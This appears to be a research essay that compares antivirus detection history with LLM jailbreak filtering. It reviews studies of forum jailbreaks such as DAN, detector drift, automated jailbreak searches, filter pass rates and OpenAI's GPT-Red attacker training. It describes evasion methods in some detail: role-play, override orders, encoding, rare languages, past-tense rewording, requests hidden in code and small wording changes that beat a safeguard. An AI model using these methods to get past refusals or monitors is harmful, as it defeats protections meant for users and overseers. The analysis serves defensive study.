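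Xu and colleagues favored their simulated attacker by letting it see the classifier's exact score for every version and try as many versions as it liked, while the classifier stayed the same. They accept that hiding the scores might make their method unworkable. But the last row of the table suggests that secrecy offers limited protection, since an attacker with a copy of Hidost and no access to PDFrate would have obtained documents that fooled PDFrate in 388 of 500 cases.

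Both classifiers failed because they relied on features that were common in the malware they had learned from but not necessary for it to work. An attacker could change those features and leave the payload alone. Xu and colleagues recommend looking for features that are hard to change without disrupting the malicious behaviour, which in practice means analysing more deeply what a file does.

### From appearance to behaviour

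Programs that watched behaviour already existed in 1992. Bontchev describes monitors, which step in when a program tries to do something typical of viruses, such as modifying another program. Monitors didn't need an update for every new virus, but PCs of the time gave every program full access to memory, so a virus could disable the monitor. Monitors also raised many false alarms, because legitimate programs do most of the same things. A user who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may well dismiss a real warning.

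Integrity checkers record a fingerprint of each program on the computer and report any later change, on the grounds that a virus has to change something to spread. Bontchev thought them the most powerful defence available, but they had trouble with ordinary software updates, and a few viruses already spread without altering any existing program. He expected that as integrity checkers became more popular, people would write viruses to target them, as they had with scanners and monitors.

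Modern products still use these ideas alongside newer ones. A sandbox runs a suspicious file in isolation and records what it does. A reputation system rates a file by its age, how many other computers have it and who published it. An allow-list permits only approved programs to run.

Reputation systems and allow-lists made polymorphism a disadvantage, because a polymorphic virus produces a file that nobody has seen before, which has no reputation and is on no list. Malware could evade signatures by looking different from known malware, and almost any change was enough. Now it also had to look like something specific that the defender already trusted.

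Monitoring behaviour went further, because it could weaken even attacks that it failed to catch. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, suggests raising an alarm when events that are rare in normal use pass some threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep the virus below it, but the virus then spreads more slowly and does less harm, even if nobody ever finds it. Some malware partly avoids this limitation by checking whether it is running in a sandbox, or test environment, and behaving harmlessly if so.

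Intruders can also work without malware. They log in with a stolen password and use the administration tools already on the computer, which security companies call "living off the land". Allow-lists permit these tools, which have excellent reputations, and the company's own administrators may use them for similar tasks every day. The defender has to judge whether this person should be using the tool for this purpose at this time, more than whether the tool itself is harmful. Cohen had already identified this difficulty when he wrote that the services a virus uses "are legitimate in legitimate uses".

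### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen also proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. Suppose such a detector, *D*, existed. An attacker could write a program that runs *D* on itself, does nothing if *D* classifies it as a virus, and infects other programs if *D* classifies it as harmless. *D* would be wrong in both cases, and the same argument applies to any detector.

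Cohen argues that the same limit applies to detecting viruses by their behaviour. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, meets Cohen's definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on its input, so a detector would still have to judge that input by its appearance.

Evans reaches the same conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* using Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will finish or run forever. Suppose someone takes any program, prevents it from changing real files, and adds an instruction to infect a file once it finishes. The modified program acts as a virus only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

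The theorem rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program, including programs built to contradict it. It does not establish how often a detector errs on the programs people actually write. It also allows a detector that errs in only one direction. For example, a detector that blocks every program misses no viruses, and an allow-list is a more usable version of that. Evans adds that real computers have finite memory, so the problem is solvable in principle, though the calculation would take impractically long.

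For any particular virus, some detector can catch it, but other viruses can evade that detector. Cohen therefore proposed using detectors that catch many viruses, even though they miss some and raise some false alarms.

White and colleagues explain why imperfect detection can be very useful. In their model, a virus can become widespread only if it infects new computers faster than people find and remove it. As an invented example, suppose an infected PC infects one other every ten weeks. If owners take 20 weeks on average to find and remove the virus, each infection leads to about two more, and the virus can spread. If antivirus software cuts this to five weeks, each infection leads to an average of about half a new one, and the virus dies out even though the software catches every infection late.

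### Did detection reduce harm?

Few studies have measured harm directly, so the six years of incident records that White and two colleagues analysed are still useful. All three worked for IBM, which made antivirus software. They found that widespread use of such software, together with central reporting of incidents, substantially reduced the number of computers affected in each incident. Their data can't fully separate the effect of the software from that of the reporting.

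White and colleagues found no such effect on the mix of viruses worldwide, although the mix did change. Viruses that infect program files fell from around half of all incidents to about a tenth within a few years. The rest were boot viruses, which spread when someone starts a computer from an infected diskette. Antivirus software could detect the common boot viruses just as well as the file viruses, so it is an unlikely cause of the change. White and colleagues attribute the change to Microsoft Windows, which often would not start on a PC with a file virus. People then had the machine repaired or reinstalled everything, which removed the virus, sometimes without their knowing they had one. Most boot viruses let Windows run normally, so they went unnoticed.

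The environment selected strongly for viruses that caused the user no trouble, and it would have done so even without antivirus software. A change in the mix of attacks therefore does not by itself show that a filter selected for the attacks that became more common.

In 1992, news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on huge numbers of computers on 6 March, and people rushed to buy antivirus software. They found far more viruses of other kinds than Michelangelo. Reported incidents fell temporarily over the next few months, partly because people had found some infections earlier than they otherwise would have and partly, White and colleagues think, because fewer viruses were circulating.

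More recent figures come mostly from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they count. WatchGuard's *H2 2025 Internet Security Report* puts the share of malware that got past signatures at 23% in the second half of 2025, down from about two thirds in the first half. The company's earlier figures vary as much. Channel Insider's *WatchGuard Report Finds 94% Increase in Network Malware* gives 20% for the third quarter of 2024 and 53% for the fourth, and Channel Insider's *WatchGuard Report Finds 40% Increase in Evasive Malware* gives more than 76% for the second quarter of 2025.

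A series like that shows no steady trend towards better disguise. It probably reflects individual campaigns, since one widely distributed piece of malware can change the share a lot once it gets a signature. WatchGuard can also count only the malware that one of its other methods caught, so the series omits anything that evaded all of them. The report also seems inconsistent, because it describes both a decline in evasive malware over encrypted connections and a rise of almost 2,000% in such detections.

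The figures on intrusions without malware show a clearer trend. According to CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* describes intruders using valid passwords and trusted software, and moving away from heavily monitored systems, which is displacement within a single organisation. WatchGuard saw something similar on PCs, where legitimate Windows programs became the most common starting point for malware infections in the last quarter of 2025.

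CrowdStrike's percentages are shares, however, so like the share of disguised requests among successful jailbreaks, they can rise without any increase in the number of cases. There was about one malware-free detection for each detection involving malware in 2020, and about 4.6 in 2025. Malware-free intrusions might have more than quadrupled while the others held steady, or the others might have fallen by over three quarters while malware-free intrusions held steady, in which case the total would have shrunk.

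The second possibility, that detection only removed the attackers who used malware, fits badly with CrowdStrike's totals. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) reports that overall intrusion activity rose 27% in the company's 2025 report and about 4% in its 2026 report. The newer figure also includes automated attacks, so the two are not comparable, but both are increases. A security company may also record more intrusions because it has more customers. Still, these totals suggest that attackers changed their methods.

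Working through trusted tools doesn't seem to have slowed intruders down either. CrowdStrike found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to another, which it says is 65% faster than in 2024. Intruders who avoid malware may need more effort to obtain passwords and more time from skilled people, but these figures don't measure either.

Detection probably limited outbreaks in well-run organisations, made known malware much harder to reuse on protected computers, and pushed many of the remaining attackers towards methods that look like ordinary work. Nobody knows how much harm it prevented overall, because there are no comparable figures for a world without it.

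### Where language models differ

A packed program can hide its payload completely until it runs, but a prompt can't completely hide a harmful request from the model, which has to understand the request to answer it. A filter as capable as the model could in principle understand it too. However, companies often use smaller models as filters to save money, and a request spread over several prompts is harder to detect.

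Malware writers can buy antivirus products and test new malware against them in private. Someone attacking a hosted model usually has to send every attempt to the company that runs it, which can log the attempts, update the filter or close the account. The attacker in Xu and colleagues' study faced none of these obstacles. An attacker who can download a model and its filter can also test in private, and the 388 documents that evaded both PDF classifiers suggest that an attack that works on the attacker's own copy may work on other systems.

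Imperfect antivirus software also succeeded partly because of how viruses spread. Removing one infection prevented the others it would have caused. Refusing a prompt prevents one harmful answer, and a prompt that gets past the filter doesn't spread to other users' conversations by itself, although people can share it.

Allow-lists also transfer poorly to chatbots. A company can list the programs its staff need, but nobody can list every acceptable question to a general chatbot. A bank could come close for a chatbot that only answers questions about accounts.

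Cohen's proof does not apply directly to language model filters either. It requires an exact definition of a virus and a program that can run the detector on itself. Harmful requests have no exact definition, and an ordinary prompt does not execute code. A perfect filter may well be impossible, but for other reasons.

The difference that most favours attackers is that it is easier to look legitimate to a chatbot than to a company's network. An intruder who wants to pass as an employee has to steal a password, and the company can ask for a second proof of identity. Someone who wants a chatbot to treat them as a doctor or a security researcher can often just say so, and the model usually has no way to check.

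## Jailbreaks shared on forums, 2022–2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people soon began sharing jailbreaks for it on Reddit and Discord. Anyone could copy one, add a question and report whether it still worked. OpenAI was updating its models during the same months, so these posts are the best public record of how jailbreaks changed while a developer patched against them, though the models are now out of date. Many of the early jailbreaks openly told the model to break its rules, which counts somewhat against the idea that filters favour whatever looks harmless.

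Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and websites for sharing prompts. Users of these sites had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, nearly four in five posted only one, but 28 worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest account shared 36 over about eight months.

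### Open defiance

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families by how similar their wording was. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. These small families lasted an average of 42 days, compared with 208 days for the 11 largest.

The earliest large family of jailbreak prompts grew out of one called DAN, short for "do anything now". These prompts told the model at length to play a character that had no rules. The harmful question then followed in plain words, so it was hardly disguised. Another large family ordered the model to swear in every sentence, and its best prompt worked more than 99% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

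Some prompt families were more deceptive. One combined orders to ignore earlier instructions with false claims about the model. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 426 in the DAN family. Another used the claim that the conversation was an exception to the usual ethical rules. This is close to a pretext, although it also draws attention to the rules.

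When Shen and colleagues compared prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were similar to ordinary prompts for games and stories, because both often ask the model to play a character. A filter based on meaning would have trouble telling them apart. The DAN prompts used role-play from the start, so later patching can't have produced the resemblance. The ordinary prompts also came from the same kinds of site as the jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues point out that these sites focus mostly on role-play and invented worlds, and don't represent how people normally use a chatbot.

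### The update of November 2023

To measure how well the jailbreaks worked, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy restricted, and checked by hand that the questions were relevant. They asked each question five times with each of 55 jailbreaks, five from each large family. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families. An answer counted as a success only if it answered the question. The table gives the success rates on three versions of GPT-3.5.

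| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain questions | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Smaller families, average | Smaller families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June update made almost no difference. After the November update, 39 of the 55 prompts from large families (70.9%) worked less than 10% of the time.

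With *d* here as the pass rate of the large families' jailbreaks and *p* as that of plain questions, *d/p* fell from about 1.7 in March to about 0.25 in November. So among people using these exact prompts, the updated model selected against jailbreaks, which on average passed less often than plain questions.

But that average combines topics with very different answer rates. In March, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of plain questions about political lobbying but 5% of those about illegal activity. If it still answered about 5% of the questions about illegal activity in November, even a jailbreak that worked 10% of the time would have helped someone asking about a crime.

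When Shen and colleagues put a simple sum inside jailbreaks that had stopped working, GPT-3.5 refused to answer, so it seemed to be refusing the jailbreak itself, whatever the question. They suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. Antivirus products made a similar mistake when they flagged harmless programs for using a packer. Many honest companies use packers, but hardly anyone needs a jailbreak to do arithmetic, so refusing the jailbreaks outright probably caused little over-refusal.

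The safeguard was fairly easy to get round. Small automatic changes to the wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 51.7% when they affected 1% of the words, to 77.8% at 5% and to 85.7% at 10%. The average prompt's success rate rose less, from 10.3% to at most 39%. The changes only made prompts less like the ones OpenAI presumably already knew, much as a virus writer could change a little code to avoid a signature. They did not make the prompts look more innocent to a human reader.

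Obscurity also seems to have helped. In March the large families worked slightly better than the small ones, but in November the small ones did better. Three prompts from the small families still worked more than 80% of the time, two of them from Discord. Some attackers may have understood that obscurity helped. One family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post its prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

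Separate classifiers added little protection at the time. Shen and colleagues tried three with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation classifier lowered the average success rate of the jailbreaks by about 9 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by 3 and 2. But OpenAI's classifier lowered the success rate of the most effective prompts by 43 points.

### A detector that went out of date

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Researchers call this drift, meaning that the prompts sent to a detector gradually become less like its training data. The dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023.

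Piet and colleagues found that the detector could be kept up to date without hand labelling. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period if it was never retrained. They then retrained it every week, using its own classifications of the past week's prompts as labels. This cut the miss rate to 0.3%, no worse than if people had labelled every prompt.

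Training the detector on its own verdicts worked, despite the risk of repeating its mistakes, because jailbreaks changed slowly. Last week's detector could still recognise nearly all of this week's jailbreaks, and the next version learned from those. The method was less reliable when it started with only one week of human labels. At a looser threshold, which flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for a detector that had human labels throughout. It also caught at most 14% of machine-generated jailbreaks, which looked nothing like the ones it had learned from.

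The threshold matters more in practice than the dataset suggests. About one prompt in six in the dataset is a jailbreak, whereas Piet and colleagues found only 54 among roughly 19,700 real conversations, or about 0.3%. At that rate, 100,000 prompts would contain about 270 jailbreaks. The retrained detector would catch nearly all of them and also flag about 100 harmless prompts, so roughly a quarter of its alarms would be false. (The 54 are probably an undercount, because Piet and colleagues only checked prompts that had led to a toxic reply.)

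They also tried active monitoring, which judges a prompt by its effect rather than its wording. When a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the monitor separates the jailbreak from the harmful request and tries it with ten other harmful questions. If the answers include at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. It missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had worked, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts. The retrained detector did better, but the monitor's accuracy didn't decline over time, and it caught far more of the machine-generated jailbreaks.

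A large caveat to these results is that Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from the popularity of just 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, they drew ten prompts at random. Half the draws favoured prompts with the most votes, to imitate newcomers, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. Each prompt entered the data only on the day its votes peaked. Some of the measured drift therefore reflects how people voted, and nobody knows how closely the votes tracked actual use.

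The other 900 or so jailbreaks came from the collection that Shen and colleagues published, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. Piet and colleagues kept only about a third of the distinct prompts labeled as jailbreaks in that collection. Many of the rest were long role-play stories, each written to get one kind of explicit content and useless with any other question.

Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector, or at least don't write their prompts to avoid it. That assumption is reasonable for measuring drift, but it makes the success of weekly retraining hard to generalise. An attacker who could test prompts against the current detector might change them too quickly for weekly retraining to keep up.

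### Why a refusal can depend on wording

Two studies have found systems that handle familiar jailbreaks well but fail on unfamiliar ones. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusal training might fail.

Some jailbreaks exploit what researchers call "competing objectives". Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. This fits the defiant prompts on forums, many of which are long lists of orders. These prompts state the harmful request openly and rely on the model's training to follow instructions.

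The other is "mismatched generalisation". A model first learns from an enormous variety of text, then from a much smaller set of examples about safety. It may therefore be able to process a request in a form that its refusal training never covered, and answer it as it would any other. Xue and colleagues' finding that models learn to refuse particular cues is consistent with this, since a request in an unfamiliar form may contain none of those cues.

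Wei and colleagues tested 30 ways of making 32 harmful requests, including asking plainly for comparison. GPT-4 answered 3% of the plain requests, but 34% when the researchers encoded the request in an unusual text format and asked for the answer in the same format. The encoding didn't raise the share that GPT-3.5 answered, because that model mostly couldn't understand it. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to this attack because it was more capable. Wei and colleagues conclude that a safeguard may need to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, since a weaker one won't understand everything the model can. Their explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis, because they had no access to either model's training data.

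A simple rewording can be enough to get around refusals. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that putting harmful requests in the past tense raised their success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 57% on a single try.

Claude v1.3, which Anthropic released in April 2023, illustrates the effects and limits of training against one kind of jailbreak. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Wei and colleagues tried four popular jailbreaks from JailbreakChat on it. Three never worked and the fourth worked on 9% of requests, whereas three of the four had worked on at least half the requests with GPT-4. Claude also refused a harmless question when it came inside a role-play jailbreak, as GPT-3.5 later did after its November update. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the methods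 tested got an answer from Claude.

Mismatched generalisation predicts that filters will let through requests unlike those in their refusal training, including some that don't look harmless. A polite question with a believable reason may pass this way, and so may a block of encoded text that any human reviewer would find suspicious. Both work as disguises against the filter. If filters select for unfamiliar requests, the surviving attacks could become stranger rather than more ordinary, and a human reviewer might find them easier to spot.

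### Did patching change the jailbreaks?

Jailbreaks got longer during 2023. They averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times as many as ordinary prompts, and their average length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released versions with better security. Attackers may have written longer prompts because the short ones had stopped working.

The June peak doesn't fit this explanation well, because the jailbreaks worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March one. Attackers would have had little to adapt to, unless ChatGPT had safeguards that the tested version lacked.

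A change in sources may also explain the later peaks in average length. Until August, most of the jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord. From September, websites such as FlowGPT supplied more than three quarters of them. FlowGPT was also the source of the more than 1,000 role-play stories, many of them long, that Piet and colleagues removed in one step. The average could have risen because more of the collection came from a site where people wrote long prompts, even if nobody had changed how they wrote. Shen and colleagues would need to compare lengths within each site to rule this out.

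Longer prompts weren't clearly better at getting answers, since the correlation between length and success was weak (0.156, where 1 would be perfect) and not statistically significant. Length also doesn't make a prompt look harmless, because a page of rules forbidding the model to refuse is more conspicuous than a single sentence.

As with HTML tricks in spam, the timing complicates the explanation for the DAN family's decline. Shen and colleagues found no new prompts from this family after October 2023 and suggest that continued patching may be the reason. However, the update that defeated most of the jailbreaks in their tests came on 6 November. OpenAI may have patched the ChatGPT website before it changed the versions that Shen and colleagues tested, or people may have lost interest in a prompt that was then nine months old.

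The posts also don't show what share of attempts were disguised, because they don't record how often each prompt was used, and people have no reason to post a plain harmful question on a jailbreak forum. They do show people adapting on purpose. Users discussed which prompts still worked, and the busiest account moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models. But much of this effort went into finding new prompts, and there is little sign that these looked more innocent than the old ones.

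Conversations with models are better evidence than forum posts. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed a sample from more than two million conversations in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations by measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. In the one dataset that covered a long enough period, users' messages stayed about as complex and as toxic as before, while the models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues conclude that people are not in an escalating arms race with the models' developers.

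The study counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt only if an automatic classifier rated the user's own words as toxic. It therefore treated harmful requests in polite language as normal and could not have detected a shift towards disguise. It is still decent evidence that toxic replies became rarer without users toning down their messages.

### How newer models differ

By 2025, prompts that told a model to defy its rules worked much less well on some leading models. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 60 harmful questions, each in about 20 variations, with some external safeguards relaxed. It found that DAN and similar older styles were "largely neutralized". The models were most vulnerable to a framing that made a harmful question look harmless.

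This is better evidence that refusal filters select for disguised requests than anything in the forum record. The questions stayed the same, so the difference in success came from the words around them. The evidence covers only pass rates, since OpenAI used a fixed list of attacks and nobody was adapting them. But if real attackers sent the same mix of attacks to these models, filtering alone would leave harmless-looking requests over-represented among the successes.

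The same tests suggest that this weakness is avoidable. Harmless-looking framing worked much less often on OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, than on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't. Most of o3's failures involved encoded text, rare languages or several methods combined.

Some jailbreaks still relied on open defiance. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a jailbreaking challenge with nine tasks. Once the analysis excluded one unusually easy task, DAN was the most effective combined strategy, with a success rate of 31.8%. The technique participants most often used on its own was a harmless-looking context, which was also the only technique to succeed at least once on every task.

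Developers have also made their tests harder, which complicates comparisons with 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test in which attackers probe the model and adapt during a conversation, and the score depends on whether the answers would meaningfully help someone do harm. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, so newer models are not always harder to jailbreak, although OpenAI regards the result as provisional.

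According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. OpenAI also tests it against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Spammers seem to have returned to old tactics once the newest filter no longer caught those tactics well. Repeating old tests should make it harder to do the same with jailbreaks.

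## Automated search for jailbreaks, 2023–2026

Forum users wrote jailbreaks by hand and learned over weeks or months which ones kept working. Since 2023, researchers have had programs that do similar work in minutes. These programs allow better experiments than forums do, because researchers can record every prompt, the filter it was tested on and the result. But researchers also write the search rules, which can produce disguised prompts whether or not disguise helps them pass the filter.

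### What a search can change

An evolutionary search scores many candidate prompts, for example by how fully the model answered each one. It keeps the best, makes variants of them, and repeats the process. Xu and colleagues' search against PDF classifiers worked the same way. In Hodgson and Knudsen's terms, this is generative selection, because the surviving prompts leave imperfect copies. Some programs vary the wording at random, while others have a language model rewrite the prompt in response to the last result, which is closer to what a person would do.

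In an automated search, the researcher fixes the harmful request in advance and lets the program vary only the wording, so the program can do little except disguise the request better. A person who gets a refusal might give up, settle for something milder or try another model, but the program can do none of these. Well-disguised prompts from such a search are therefore weak evidence of how often real attackers use disguise.

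A search can still appear to succeed by making the request less harmful, since milder questions are more likely to be answered. To prevent this, *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack on a filter as successful only if a separate model judges that the disguised prompt is still a request for the same harmful thing.

Some searches also require text that sounds natural. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models by attacking them. When this model looks for jailbreaks, the researchers reject any attack that doesn't resemble a plausible conversation. They also reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a superficial change, such as a translation.

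Both rules make sense for a developer who wants to find attacks that people might really send. But because they restrict GPT-Red to plausible attacks, its successful jailbreaks would look plausible even if the filter did not select for plausibility.

### Disguised from one filter, obvious to another

Many of the early searches targeted models with no separate classifier. Xin and colleagues tested how well such attacks work when there is one. They ran ten published attacks, most of them automated, on 417 harmful requests and checked the prompts and answers with six filters, one at a time. To measure over-refusal, they paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic.

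At least one filter could detect nearly every kind of attack. The most successful attack on Mistral-7B, a small open model, got harmful answers 99% of the time without a filter. Five of the six filters stopped every attempt and the sixth let 22% through, an average of 4%. The table compares this attack with two others on the same model, using four of the filters.

| Attack on Mistral-7B | Success without a filter | Passed Llama Guard | Passed InjecGuard | Passed GradSafe | Passed o3 |
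|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search on a fixed template | 99% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Repeated rewriting by a language model | 98% | 8% | 55% | 11% | 1% |
| Request hidden in program code | 42% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

InjecGuard stopped every request hidden in code but missed more than half of the rewritten ones. GradSafe stopped most of the rewritten requests but none of those in code. GradSafe examines how the model reacts internally to a prompt paired with the start of a compliant answer, and Xin and colleagues explain that this method depends heavily on the prompt being a meaningful question. On GPT-4o, the code attack also passed GradSafe every time, and it never passed InjecGuard or a third filter, PromptGuard.

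Whether a prompt counts as disguised therefore depends on the filter. Each filter selects for the prompts it misses, which another filter may catch every time. If a company replaced GradSafe with InjecGuard, the successful attacks against it would change from requests hidden in code to rewritten prose, even if attackers did nothing differently.

Xin and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to read naturally hold up better against filters. Their data support this only modestly. Their main example had an average pass rate of 25% on Vicuna-7B, another small open model, but about two thirds of that average came from one filter, GradSafe, which let 99% through. Its average against the other five filters was about 10%, still better than the template search, which never passed any of those five.

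The finding that some filter catches nearly everything is also weaker than it sounds, because PromptGuard flagged all the harmless requests too. Xin and colleagues' results with o3 as a filter are more convincing. It let through fewer than 5% of attempts in most cases. It even caught nearly all the attacks that spread a request over several turns, since the harmful purpose was visible in the conversation as a whole. This fits Wei and colleagues' suggestion that a safeguard may need to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects.

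However, o3 took about seven seconds and cost about a cent per sample, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. o3 also wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless requests, compared with 6% for Llama Guard. Both rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, where fewer harmless questions touch on dangerous topics.

These pass rates include attempts that the model refused. That hardly matters for the template search: if 99% of attempts succeed and 22% pass GradSafe, then between 21% and 22% do both. It matters a lot for the code attack, which succeeded 42% of the time and passed OpenAI's moderation classifier 64% of the time, so the share that did both could be anywhere from 6% to 42%. Xin and colleagues analysed the successful attacks separately only for Mistral-7B, so their results for the other six models can't show how disguised the successful attacks were.

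These attacks also did not adapt to the filters. Attacks that do adapt can succeed far more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past most of the 12 defences they tested more than 90% of the time.

### What survived eight defences at once

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, compared 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions that companies' policies forbid. They tested 16 of the attacks against eight defences, separately and all together. The table groups these 16 by the kind of prompt they produce.

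| Kind of attack | Number of attacks | Success without the defences | Success with all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular jailbreaks from the web | 3 | 43–62% | 0% |
| Automated variations on known jailbreaks | 4 | 56–87% | 0% |
| Encoded text or a rare language | 3 | 16–30% | 2–6% |
| Optimised strings of odd text | 1 | 57% | 2% |
| Endings written by a specially trained model | 1 | 34% | 4% |
| Varied, natural-sounding prompts | 4 | 45–65% | 16–36% |

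Without defences, the most successful attack was the template search that also did best on Mistral-7B in Xin and colleagues' tests. Its success rate was 87%, which the eight defences reduced to zero. Chu and colleagues explain that such searches start from a few known jailbreaks, so their prompts resemble one another and are easy to recognise.

These results allow a rough calculation of sorting with real pass rates. If people used all 16 attacks equally often, the four that produce varied, natural prompts would account for 29% of successes without the defences and 83% with them. Total successes would fall by 87%, and even those four attacks would lose almost two thirds of theirs. None of this change comes from adaptation, because the defences judged finished prompts and the attacks could not respond.

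Variety alone doesn't explain which attacks still worked. The attack that adds odd text doesn't start from a known jailbreak either, yet its success rate fell to 2%. One of the eight defences blocks text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. Used alone, this defence cut the success rate of the odd-text attack from 57% to 9% and of requests in Zulu from 30% to 4%. It had no effect on the four natural-sounding attacks.

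The forum record did not settle whether filters would make jailbreaks stranger or more ordinary. A perplexity filter clearly favours jailbreaks in ordinary language, while a filter trained on a list of known jailbreaks favours those not on the list, which could be strange or ordinary.

Ordinary language can still be openly harmful, and Chu and colleagues did not measure how harmless the surviving prompts looked. The method with the highest survival rate, 36%, does work partly by replacing telltale words with harmless-seeming ones. The two methods that have a language model rewrite the request had survival rates of 16% and 19%.

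Disguising a prompt so that it survives the defences seems to take an attacker little extra time. The attack that best withstood them took about three minutes per question, roughly as long as the template search that the defences eliminated, and the two rewriting attacks took between four and five minutes. These times are approximate because several of the attacks relied on outside services.

The two studies' results for PromptGuard conflict. Chu and colleagues found that it let through 85% and 90% of the prompts from the two rewriting attacks, while Xin and colleagues found that it flagged nearly all prompts from the same attacks. PromptGuard has separate labels for jailbreaks and for injected instructions, so the studies may have counted different labels as a block. Either way, knowing which filter was used is not enough to predict which attacks it tends to let through.

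### How much the disguise helped

In Chu and colleagues' tests, disguise made success much more likely where models usually refused plain questions, but less likely where they usually answered them. With no added defences, the models answered 42% of plain questions overall, though the rate varied widely by category. For questions about illegal activities, success rose from 3% for plain questions to an average of 42% across all 17 attacks. For questions about concealing the use of AI, it fell from 94% to 67%.

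Comparisons like this vary the disguise while holding the questions fixed, as Sober recommends. But Chu and colleagues give no results for plain questions under the eight defences, so the ratio *d/p* is unknown where it matters most. If the defences stopped nearly all plain questions, the surviving attacks had a large advantage over them, but if many of the milder plain questions got through, some of the 16–36% may come from questions that needed no disguise.

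Disguises also transferred poorly between models overall. Chu and colleagues took prompts that nine of the attacks had developed on Vicuna and tried them on the other eight models. The prompts succeeded 44% of the time on average, barely more than the 40% for plain questions. For questions about illegal activities, the rates were 26% and 3%. A disguise developed for one model can therefore still be useful on another, mainly for the requests that companies most want to block.

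Every two weeks from January to August 2024, Chu and colleagues also repeated the attacks that need no access to a model's internals. In mid-February, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-3.5 they were testing. Almost every attack became less effective, especially the fixed jailbreaks from the web and most of the encoded requests. The two rewriting attacks and one search that starts from known jailbreaks lost comparatively little effectiveness.

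OpenAI listed the same version of GPT-4 throughout, and the success of attacks on it changed little. GPT-4 is therefore a rough comparison group, which the forum data lacked, so the drop on GPT-3.5 probably came from the update rather than from a change in how the researchers ran the tests.

### Training an attacker against its defenders

In all these tests, either the attack or the filter was fixed, but GPT-Red's training changed both. OpenAI designed GPT-Red mainly for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, or writes a message meant to override the developer's instructions. Its training included fewer jailbreaks, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusal filters.

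In each round, the researchers give GPT-Red a goal and one place where it may write, such as a single search result. It can test drafts on the defending model before submitting a final attack. It earns a reward if the attack works and obeys the rules. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, and both then learn from the result. Wallace and colleagues report that whenever a defender learned to resist one kind of attack, the attacker's success rate dipped and it then moved on to another kind.

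The attacker's disguises again depended on the defenders it faced. It often settled on a narrow range of attacks against a single defender, but with several it learned to probe each one's weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed against the others.

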